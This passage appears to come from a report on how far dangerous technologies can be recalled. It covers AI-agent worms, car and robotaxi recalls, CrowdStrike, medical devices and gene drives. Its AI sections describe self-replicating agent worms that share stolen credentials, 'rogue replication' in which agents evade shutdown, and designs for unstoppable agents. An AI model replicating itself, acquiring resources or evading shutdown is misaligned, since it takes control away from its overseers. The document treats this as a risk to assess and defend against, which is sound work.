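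Several experts think the danger is overstated. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The limits that both research teams report support this view. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about an AI acting outside human control. A worm is just as hard to withdraw, however, whether a criminal released it or it released itself. David Lie of the University of Toronto calls the experimental worm a "wake-up call", but tells Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that AI can also find and repair the flaws the worm exploits. If defenders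 make those repairs first, the worm will copy itself more slowly even before any cleanup begins.

AI may cause worm damage sooner by helping people write conventional worms. Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, argue that the hard part of building another WannaCry is finding an exceptional flaw that gives control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers find such a flaw within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures are little more than informed guesses. The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti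 now consider both dates conservative.

Respondents also judged two ways of reducing the risk: keeping the model hosted, with safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start before publishing its weights. The median respondent thought both would help, but several doubted that four months was enough. Neither measure would help once a worm was spreading, because this kind of worm contains no AI and would keep running even if the model were withdrawn.

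### What a recall would require

Defenders first have to find the copies. Machines infected with Conficker checked in every day, which gave defenders a list of them, but a worm with no central server provides no such list. A copied model does leave traces, including large transfers (about 119 gigabytes for the biggest model in Palisade's tests), heavy use of specialised chips and searches for new targets. However, companies that work with AI produce much of the same activity legitimately. Air and colleagues also found that the agents set up each copy differently, so a defender who searches for one pattern will miss some copies.

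Next, the defenders have to take away the agent's computing power and credentials. Cloud companies can shut down infected machines they host, and network operators can isolate others. The defenders need to replace passwords and access keys everywhere, even on machines that look clean, because the experimental worm shared stolen passwords among its copies. If the agent uses a hosted model, the provider also has to revoke the agent's key. The defenders must then delete the program, its configuration files and any task that restarts it, check the backups, and fix the flaw that let it in.

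They have to do most of this at the same time. Each run of the Guan experiment began with a single machine and reached about 20 others in a week. A company that cleaned 20 machines and missed one could therefore have just as many infected a week later, unless it had also repaired the flaws. It is safer to disconnect every suspect machine first, even though this stops legitimate work, then reconnect each one after checking it.

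No single organisation has the authority to do all this. A company can disconnect its own computers, but not those of other companies the worm has reached. US courts have sometimes let the FBI delete malicious software from private computers, as in the PlugX case announced in January 2025. That operation relied on PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, and the court's permission covered only computers in the United States.

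An agent that rents its machines would be harder to notice than a worm, because no victim would complain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed this possibility in 2024 as part of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown by themselves. At the time, models could not complete all the necessary steps. Developers have since relaxed their rules on autonomous replication, even as models have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but in 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint, and in 2026 it removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Someone assessing a new agent therefore can't assume that it had to pass a replication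 test, and should ask for the results of one.

Some people are trying to build agents that nobody, including their creators, can stop. A common design gives the agent its own cryptocurrency to pay for machines and runs it in a sealed part of the processor, where the machine's owner can't read or change it. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, agents that earn enough can create new ones. The owner can still switch the machine off, so an agent with one host is easy to stop. It becomes hard to stop when many independent hosts run copies and nobody has a list of them. An assessor should count the hosts who would have to act and disregard the developer's claim that the agent is unstoppable.

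In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, examined what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It considered disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet everywhere, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. The explosions and the shutdown would stop hospitals, payments and food deliveries along with the AI, and the hunting programs would repeat Welchia's approach on a larger scale. Shutting down the internet would also leave every stored copy in place, so the AI could start spreading again when the connection returned unless people had found and deleted those copies first.

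## Cars, medical devices and other products with software inside

A carmaker usually has a record of every car it has built, whereas nobody has a list of the machines a worm has reached. Embedded systems therefore tend to belong at level 2 or 3 of the scale, depending on whether the manufacturer can change them remotely. They also provide the best evidence on how withdrawals turn out, because US carmakers must report how many cars they repair after each recall.

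### How a car recall works

A recall begins when the manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, finds that a car has a safety defect or breaks a safety standard. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer files a defect report that identifies the affected cars, summarises the problem and describes its plans for a free remedy. It then traces the owners, mainly through registration records, and has 60 days from filing the defect report to write to them. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the manufacturer sends an interim letter and a second one later.

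The regulator reviews the letters and the remedy. The manufacturer files quarterly reports for two years, then annual reports for three more, on how many cars it has repaired. If the regulator doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation called a recall query. Private owners can ignore the letter and keep driving.

To measure the result, NHTSA uses this formula:

completion rate = cars remedied ÷ (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

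Leaving exported cars out of the completion rate can make a withdrawal look more complete than it is. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars and repairs 60,000, while 10,000 others have gone abroad. The completion rate is 67 per cent because it is based on the 90,000 cars still in the country, but the exported cars still have the fault, and only 60 per cent of all the recalled cars have been repaired. A measure of reach should leave out scrapped cars, which can't hurt anyone, but count exported and stolen ones. NHTSA also says it can't verify the manufacturers' figures with the data it has.

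### Workshop visits and over-the-air updates

In recalls from 2010 to 2022, major manufacturers had remedied 61 per cent of the cars by the fifth quarterly report, about 15 months after the remedy became available. That is close to the 64 per cent at the same point in the invented figures used earlier for a product that needs a workshop visit.

Owners of new cars respond best to recalls, probably because they still go to the manufacturer's dealers for servicing and the dealers have their addresses. About 80 per cent of cars get the remedy when owners hear within 60 days that it is available, compared with about 50 per cent when the remedy takes a year. Some of that gap may be due to other differences between quick and delayed recalls. The huge Takata airbag recall, for example, involved many old cars as well as a shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz completed only 12.2 per cent of its Takata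 repairs, against 70.2 per cent in its other recalls.

An over-the-air update requires much less of the owner. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars over Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and sent them new software. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7 per cent of the cars had the remedy by the first quarterly report and 98.8 per cent by the eighth.

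| Recalls | Completion by the fifth quarterly report |
|---|---|
| All recalls by major manufacturers, 2010–2022 | 61% |
| Recalls in which the oldest car was at most three years old, 2018–2022 | 84% |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall, 2023 (over the air) | 98.4% |

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing recalls or manufacturers in this way, because parts shortages and other delays affect only some remedies. The Tesla figure also comes from a single recall. Most of the cars in that recall were fairly new, so the 84 per cent in the second row is a fairer comparison than the 61 per cent in the first. Even at 84 per cent, the share of cars left unrepaired is ten times Tesla's.

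After eight quarters, 23,728 Teslas still lacked the update. Tesla reported none of the two million cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe, so some of those without the update are probably no longer on the road.

We can also use these figures to roughly check the scale. If the unrepaired share fell at a steady proportional rate from the recall until the end of March 2024, the exposure in the first year was about 56 days, just inside level 2. The true figure is probably lower, because most connected cars can receive an update within a few weeks. GAO, which audits US government programmes, reports that regulators are seeing more and more recalls that manufacturers can carry out this way.

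### Doubts about Tesla's remedy

A high completion rate shows that cars have received an update, but not that the update works. According to Tesla's description of the defect, quoted in NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*, Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA agreed in its *EA22002 Close Resume* that the old controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances. The update was meant to keep drivers more attentive. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened a recall query to find out whether the new controls and warnings were good enough.

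In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall remedy. Its engineers also tested cars with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the regulator also objected that owners had to opt in to the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

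The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since no warning prevents every crash. Crash rates per mile before and after the update would be better evidence. The test result is harder to dismiss, although it covers only one condition. The opt-in matters most for measuring recallability, because a car can have the new software and still behave as it did before. An assessor should count the cars in which the remedy is active.

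### Robotaxi fleets

Robotaxi companies can withdraw a fleet nearly as easily as a hosted model, because they own the cars and don't have to trace anybody. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company had stopped driverless service nationwide. The legal recall, which covered the software in 950 vehicles, came in November, when none of them was carrying passengers without a human driver.

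Alphabet's Waymo has also filed recalls for faults it had already addressed. Its May 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles covered only software older than a version from November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

The next recall covered 3,067 Waymo robotaxis, according to NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. They could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected vehicle had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall in December 2025, a completion rate of 100 per cent on the first day. But in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over the same behaviour. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened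 after Waymo said it had finished the update.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis for a similar problem on freeways, where they might enter closed construction zones, as Dent reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA.

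Waymo's cars were on freeways again by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes, but three more entered them within days. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November.

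Nobody was hurt in these freeway incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that responded badly to police directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for that problem two weeks earlier.

Waymo gets its best results by removing one function and leaving the rest. It can keep every car off freeways while its city service continues, even without knowing why the software misreads cones. It did the same with flooded roads. NHTSA reports that by 20 April 2026 all affected cars had tighter weather limits, while the permanent repair was still in development. This works only if Waymo keeps the limit in place until it has good evidence that the repair works.

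### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

Waymo's faulty cars could still receive updates. But on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file that disabled its customers' machines, and it then had to repair them.

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC to Windows computers running its security software. It made them crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike replaced the file 78 minutes later, and computers that connected after that had no problem. But Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were already affected. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many were in airlines, banks and hospitals.

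Many of these machines crashed before they could download the corrected file, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July. By then Delta Air Lines had cancelled about 7,000 flights. At an assumed 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand would have taken more than 2 million hours.

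CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes (about 0.05 days), which by itself would be an excellent result. The residue, which includes the crashed computers and cancelled flights, depended on how many machines loaded the file in that time. An assessor should therefore ask whether a faulty version could stop a device from receiving its replacement. A device is much easier to repair if it keeps the previous version and returns to it automatically after several failed starts.

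### Recalls of medical devices

For AI, the most useful figures come from medicine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records up to November 2024, and found that 60 of them, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled. Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, because the study counted every pairing of a device with a recall number.

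Of those recalls, 43.4 per cent came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate in earlier research on all devices cleared by the same route. That route, called 510(k), doesn't require a trial on patients. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

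This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that test their devices may also build them more carefully. Products of publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but their devices could also be more widely used and so produce more complaints.

The AI wasn't at fault in every recall. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. But the study left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so a manufacturer that quietly replaced a bad model would not appear in it.

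At the end of the study, 108 of the recalls (59.3 per cent) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. We can't infer from this how many devices are still in use, and some of the recalls may lack only paperwork. But the early recalls are a good reason to have a working withdrawal method by the day a device goes on sale.

For some medical devices, the remedy can injure the patient. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have drained the battery or changed the patient's heart rate. Nobody knew of a patient harmed this way. The remedy was new software, which a doctor installed in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a simple backup mode at 67 beats a minute.

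Abbott estimated the risks of the update from its experience with earlier ones. The right-hand column applies each rate to all 465,000 pacemakers.

| What could go wrong | Chance | Expected cases if everyone had the update |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old software reloads | 0.161% | about 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working | 0.003% | about 14 |

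If a pacemaker failure is equally harmful whatever its cause, the update makes sense only for patients whose chance of a disabling attack is above 0.003 per cent, about 1 in 33,000. In practice, a failure in a clinic is less dangerous than one at home because staff can help at once. For patients who depended completely on their pacemakers, the FDA advised doctors to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement device were at hand. Requiring a visit made the withdrawal slower, but in this case safer, than a remote update would have been.

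### AI models inside phones, robots and factory machines

A manufacturer can update a model stored on a device like any other file. On many Android phones, for instance, several apps share Google's small Gemini Nano model through a system service. If the model has a fault, Google can replace it once instead of waiting for each app's developer to do so.

Whether the manufacturer can replace the model depends mostly on the state of the device. The levels in the table are rough judgements.

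| State of the device | How use of a faulty model ends | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Online and supported | The manufacturer sends a new model or disables the function | 2, or 1 if the manufacturer also owns the device |
| Offline but supported | The owner connects the device, or a technician visits | 3 |
| Unsupported | The owner learns of the fault and stops using the device | 3 or 4 |
| Impossible to patch | Somebody replaces the hardware | 3 with a register of owners, otherwise 4 |

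Many factories keep their machines off the internet to protect them from attackers, and change software only when production stops for maintenance. If each machine stops once a year, with the dates spread evenly, the average machine would run a faulty model for about six months after a recall. Being offline would also protect these machines from a bad remote update like CrowdStrike's.

A device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer closes or loses interest. In December 2024 the company Embodied announced that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would soon stop working because it relied on the company's servers. The company later released software that let owners run their own server. A robot with its own model on board would instead keep working after its manufacturer had gone, but nobody would be there to repair a fault or send a warning.

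Some hardware can't accept a new model. The Canadian company Taalas designs chips with a model's weights built into the circuits, which makes the model run very fast. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the owner could restrict what it was connected to, but could replace it only by changing the chip.

Even an online, supported robot can be hard to recall if someone else gets control of it first. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids and two four-legged models. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and a program on that robot could then infect others nearby without human help. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but said it stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had fixed most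 of the problem and would send out updates.

The flaw has been demonstrated, but there is no known outbreak. An attacker with complete control of a robot could probably also block the update meant to remove the malicious program. Owners would then have to deal with each robot by hand, while infected robots might infect others that hadn't updated. The product would have gone from level 2 to level 5 without any change in how Unitree sold it.

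### When switching off is more dangerous

Samsung used a software update to help recall the Galaxy Note 7, whose batteries could catch fire. In autumn 2016 the company recalled all of the phones, about 1.9 million in the United States. By early December, US customers had returned more than 93 per cent. Samsung then announced an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging, and in January 2017 it put returns at about 96 per cent worldwide. The update probably persuaded some of the last owners to return their phones, but the first figure covers only US customers, and returns might have kept rising anyway.

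The US phone company Verizon at first refused to send Samsung's update to its customers, saying that people with no other phone would be unable to call for help in an emergency during the holidays. It released the update in January. Samsung's concern about fires and Verizon's concern about leaving people without a phone were both reasonable.

To decide whether to withdraw a faulty system, an operator has to compare the harm it causes with the harm from having none. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to warn nurses when patients are getting worse. A fault makes the model miss 50 of every 1,000 emergencies, but nurses working without it would miss 100, so switching it off would double the number missed. If the hospital still has an older version that misses only 20, it can withdraw the faulty one and be safer the same day. The best choice therefore depends on what replacement is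 available, and the operator can prepare one before anything goes wrong.

A good fallback keeps the most important function going and doesn't depend on the part that failed. Abbott's pacemakers, for example, have a simple backup mode inside the device that keeps the heart beating without anyone's help. Switching off is often a poor fallback for machines that move. A two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so it needs enough control to sit down first. The fallback for Cruise's robotaxi was to pull over after a collision, but the software did not recognise that a person was underneath the car.

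The fallback also has to work when many devices need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at the same time that some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo then suspended its service. A test with one car and one dead light would have shown the fallback working, but would not have revealed the delays caused by many simultaneous requests.

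A company that plans to withdraw a model from thousands of devices should test the fallback on many of them at once, with the staff and network connections it would have in a real emergency. It should also find out how long the fallback can last. A hospital can keep paper records for a day when its computers fail, but may not be able to treat its usual number of patients that way for a month.

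## Gene drives and the design of releases that can be stopped

Modified insects cannot be updated after release the way software can, so anyone who releases them has to build in limits on their spread beforehand or have another way of stopping them ready. Biologists have worked hardest on this problem for gene drives, genetic elements that pass to more than half of an animal's offspring. A small release could spread a drive through a whole wild population, which is the same basic problem that computer worms pose.

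### How a drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one at random to each offspring. A modern gene drive changes these odds with CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. The drive includes a gene for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide that directs Cas9 to one site. If a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, Cas9 cuts the ordinary copy of the gene in the cells that will become eggs or sperm. Each cell then repairs the cut using the copy with the drive as a template, so both copies end up carrying the drive. More than 90 per cent of offspring inherit a drive, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

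Let q be the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population that mates at random. A proportion 2q(1 − q) of the animals then have one drive copy and one ordinary copy. If the drive converts the ordinary copy at a rate c, each of these animals passes the drive to (1 + c)/2 of its offspring instead of half. When the drive costs its carriers nothing, its share in the next generation is

q′ = q + c × q × (1 − q).

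The table shows what happens if c is 0.9 and the drive starts at 1 per cent.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the drive | 1% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 12% | 22% | 37% | 58% | 80% | 95% | 99% |

An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent throughout. Ten generations take about a year in mosquitoes and a few years in rats.

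Some drives spread a useful trait, such as an inability to carry malaria. Others break a gene that females need to reproduce, so that the population shrinks or dies out. Drives of this second kind spread more slowly because they greatly reduce fitness, meaning that carriers leave fewer offspring. But only a large reduction stops a strong drive. While the drive in the table is rare, it passes to 1.9 times as many offspring as an ordinary gene would, so it can still spread if carriers have up to 47 per cent fewer offspring than other mosquitoes.

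Resistance also slows a drive. Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends of the DNA without copying the drive, which usually alters the site so that Cas9 no longer recognises it. If the drive harms its carriers, animals with the altered site gradually replace them. The sea or a mountain range can also limit a drive's spread by keeping populations apart.

Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, used mathematical models based on measurements from real drives to test whether resistance would keep an escaped drive from spreading far, as some researchers had hoped. In the models, resistance prevented the drives from reaching every animal in a large population, but even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to invade after a small release, and then to invade neighbouring populations that exchanged very few animals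 with the first.

A few escaped mosquitoes can be enough to start an invasion, even with a weak drive. Suppose each copy of the drive leaves an average of 1.1 copies in the next generation, with the number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). A single escaped mosquito with one copy would fail to start an invasion 82 per cent of the time, but if ten escaped, the chance that all ten lines died out would be only about 14 per cent. Real mosquitoes vary more than this in how many offspring they leave, which makes early extinction more likely, but a laboratory could hardly rely on that for safety.

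### Designs that stop by themselves

Developers can choose how long a modification lasts and how far it spreads. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes distinguishes self-limiting modifications, which disappear unless people keep releasing insects, from self-sustaining ones. Researchers have proposed several designs between the two extremes.

| Design | After releases stop | How to end it sooner |
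|---|---|---|
| Sterile insects | They leave no offspring, so the modification ends with them | Rarely necessary |
| Self-limiting insects | Some descendants inherit the modification, but it dies out | Stop releases and wait |
| Daisy-chain drive | It spreads for some generations, then runs down | Stop releases and wait, or add ordinary insects |
| Threshold-dependent drive | It persists where it is common and disappears where it is rare | Add enough ordinary insects |
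| Self-sustaining drive | It keeps spreading | No proven method |

Of the two middle designs, a daisy-chain drive limits how long the modification can spread, while a threshold-dependent drive limits where the modification can establish itself, though it may stay there permanently.

*Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) describes a drive split into several parts. In a chain of three, part C makes part B spread and part B makes part A spread, but nothing makes part C spread. If carriers of part C have 10 per cent fewer offspring than other insects, its share falls to about an eighth of the starting level in 20 generations. Part B then loses its advantage and declines too, followed by part A. The main danger is that a rare exchange of DNA between the parts could let one of them copy itself, which would make the drive self-sustaining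 instead of self-limiting. To make this less likely, the team looked for guide sequences that have little in common.

A threshold-dependent drive spreads only when its frequency in the population is above a certain level, and dies out below it. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) simulates designs in which the drive breaks ordinary copies of an essential gene and includes a working replacement. Offspring that inherit broken copies without the replacement die, so the drive's share rises. In some versions, this advantage outweighs the drive's disadvantages only when the drive is already common, which creates the threshold.

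A gene drive that spreads only above a threshold can be recalled by releasing ordinary insects until the drive's share of the population falls below that threshold. The table gives an invented example of a village with 10,000 mosquitoes, assuming that released insects survive and mate as well as local ones.

| Threshold | Drive insects needed to establish it | Ordinary insects needed to remove it after full spread |
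|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 1,111 | over 90,000 |
| 50% | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| 80% | over 40,000 | over 2,500 |

A drive that is easy to establish is therefore hard to recall. A self-sustaining drive has a threshold near zero, so releasing any realistic number of ordinary insects cannot remove it and would only give it more genes to convert.

The thresholds are uncertain. Several of these designs have a threshold only because the drive harms its carriers, and that harm may be smaller in the wild than in a cage. A developer who overestimates the harm could release a drive that spreads much more easily than planned. Recalling a mosquito drive this way also raises an ethical problem, because people would have to release tens of thousands of insects that can carry malaria.

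### Recalling one drive with another

In 2014 the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues proposed a "reversal" drive that would overwrite the changes made by an earlier drive, in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*. The reversal drive has a slightly different DNA sequence at the target site, so the first drive can't cut it. If necessary, a third drive could then restore the gene's original sequence, but the genes for Cas9 and the guide RNAs would remain in the population.

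Releasing a remedy may not eliminate a gene drive, although the proposal made drives sound fairly safe because any mistake seemed to have a remedy. Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, mathematically modelled several such remedies and found that success depended on the type of remedy and the timing and size of its release. In some cases the drive and its remedy coexisted indefinitely, and in others their numbers rose and fell in cycles.

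The cycles can arise because each type has an advantage over one of the others. The first drive converts ordinary genes, and the reversal drive converts the first drive. Once the first drive is rare, however, the reversal drive has little left to convert, and ordinary insects outbreed its carriers if carrying it reduces fitness. The first drive can then spread again by converting the ordinary genes that have returned. A regulator who sampled the population while the first drive was rare might wrongly conclude that the recall had worked.

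An "immunizing" reversal drive avoids this problem by converting both ordinary genes and the first drive. According to the review *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives*, models predict that it would quickly replace both, however many insects people released. But if the first drive is meant to shrink the population and has already produced resistant genes, those genes may eventually outcompete the immunizing drive. Researchers have barely tested this approach in living animals. The immunizing drive is also self-sustaining, so people would have to accept a second permanent release to correct the first.

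Another option is to release insects with a version of the gene that resists the drive. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* explains that this works poorly against drives that spread a trait while doing little harm to their carriers, because resistant insects then have little advantage. Suppose the drive has already replaced the ordinary gene, and people release enough resistant insects to make up 10 per cent of the population. If each copy of the drive halves the number of offspring, the resistant gene reaches 50 per cent in just over three generations. If each copy reduces the number by only 2 per cent, it takes about 109 generations, or roughly a decade for mosquitoes. Even if the method succeeds, it leaves a population of resistant insects rather than restoring the original one.

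In 2020, Xu and colleagues built two genetic elements that neutralise gene drives in fruit flies. Both contain guide RNAs but no Cas9, so they can copy themselves only in flies that have the drive, because they use its Cas9. The first, called an e-CHACR, breaks the drive's Cas9 gene. The second, an ERACR, cuts on both sides of the drive and replaces it. The review *Gene drives* reports that e-CHACRs inactivated Cas9 with more than 99 per cent efficiency within ten generations, although the disabled drive stayed in the genome. ERACRs remove the drive but occasionally exchange DNA with it.

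This is a good laboratory result, but the drive in the first table also took ten generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent. Even if biologists had a remedy ready when they noticed the problem, the drive could affect most of the population before the remedy took full effect.

*A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* (2021) reports the best test of a remedy for a gene drive in malaria mosquitoes. A drive designed to suppress mosquitoes wiped out the populations in untreated cages after 6 and 11 generations. In other cages, the team released males once with a gene for a protein that blocks Cas9, and the populations survived. The experiment is stronger evidence than a model, but caged mosquitoes can't avoid meeting the released males. In the wild, the remedy would have to reach every place the drive had reached, possibly in several countries.

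A working reversal drive would still not undo everything. The European Food Safety Authority's 2020 review of its guidance, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, notes that reversal drives may not restore the original genes or fully repair the ecological effects. If a predator had starved because its prey disappeared, correcting the prey's genes would not bring the predator back. The 2024 article *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* still describes reversal methods as "theoretical possibilities" and suggests another option for a first trial, insecticide, which is less precise but which people already know how to use.

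Esvelt changed his mind about using self-sustaining drives for conservation. New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and gene drives looked like a possible tool. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, Esvelt and Gemmell (2017) warned that a standard self-sustaining drive could spread far beyond the intended area, and compared building one to creating a highly invasive species. The brushtail possum, for example, is a pest in New Zealand but native to Australia. They recommended developing local designs for conservation instead. Noble and Esvelt's 2018 modelling paper makes an exception for purposes such as preventing malaria, where people may want to change every wild population of the species.

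People may also spread an organism on purpose. In 1997, after New Zealand's government had decided against introducing a virus that kills rabbits, farmers illegally imported it and spread it themselves. A country that develops a useful gene drive against its own pests therefore can't assume that its border, or its neighbours' laws, will contain the drive.

### From the laboratory to the field

Because a remedy may fail, the main safeguard is to prevent an accidental release. In 2015 leading gene-drive researchers jointly recommended that laboratories use several different barriers at once. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* describes the main types. Laboratories can keep the animals behind physical barriers, work where an escaped animal would find no mates, or use strains that can't breed with wild ones. They can also use a split drive, which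 keeps Cas9 in a separate part of the genome from the element that spreads. Since the Cas9 gene is inherited normally, an escaped split drive should gradually stop spreading, much as a daisy chain does.

The barriers should fail for different reasons. If two independent barriers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Two locked doors offer much less protection if the same careless employee could leave both open. A split drive in a locked room is safer, because leaving the door open cannot rejoin the drive's parts.

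The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed gene-drive research in 2016 and found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but supported laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials. They recommended testing in phases, with a decision before each phase about whether to continue. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance sets out a similar sequence for mosquitoes. Tests begin in the laboratory, move to confined field conditions such as large outdoor cages, and then proceed to open releases that start small and grow in stages. Surveillance continues after the mosquitoes are in general use.

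This path suits self-limiting insects well. If a small release goes wrong, the researchers stop and the modification dies out. But with a self-sustaining drive, a small open release may become a large one without anyone deciding to enlarge it. Noble and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 to the controlled field trials that the National Academies had tentatively supported. With such a drive, researchers can be confident of turning back only until they move from cages to the open air, and they have to decide on that move without any evidence from the wild.

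Researchers can reduce this problem by testing less persistent versions first. Target Malaria, a non-profit research programme, planned to start with sterile mosquitoes, then use males that father mostly sons, and only later a gene drive. On 1 July 2019 its team released sterile males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa (*Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, Springer Nature Communities). Researchers can use such trials to learn how far the mosquitoes fly, how long they live and whether villagers accept the work, but not how a drive behaves over many generations, which is what a regulator would most want to know before approving one.

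### Burkina Faso and the moratorium debate

The second stage in Burkina Faso lasted a week. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of the male-biased mosquitoes, which had no gene drive, and the villages concerned agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend all work, and four days later the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. APA News reports that the authorities had sealed the facilities holding the modified mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples.

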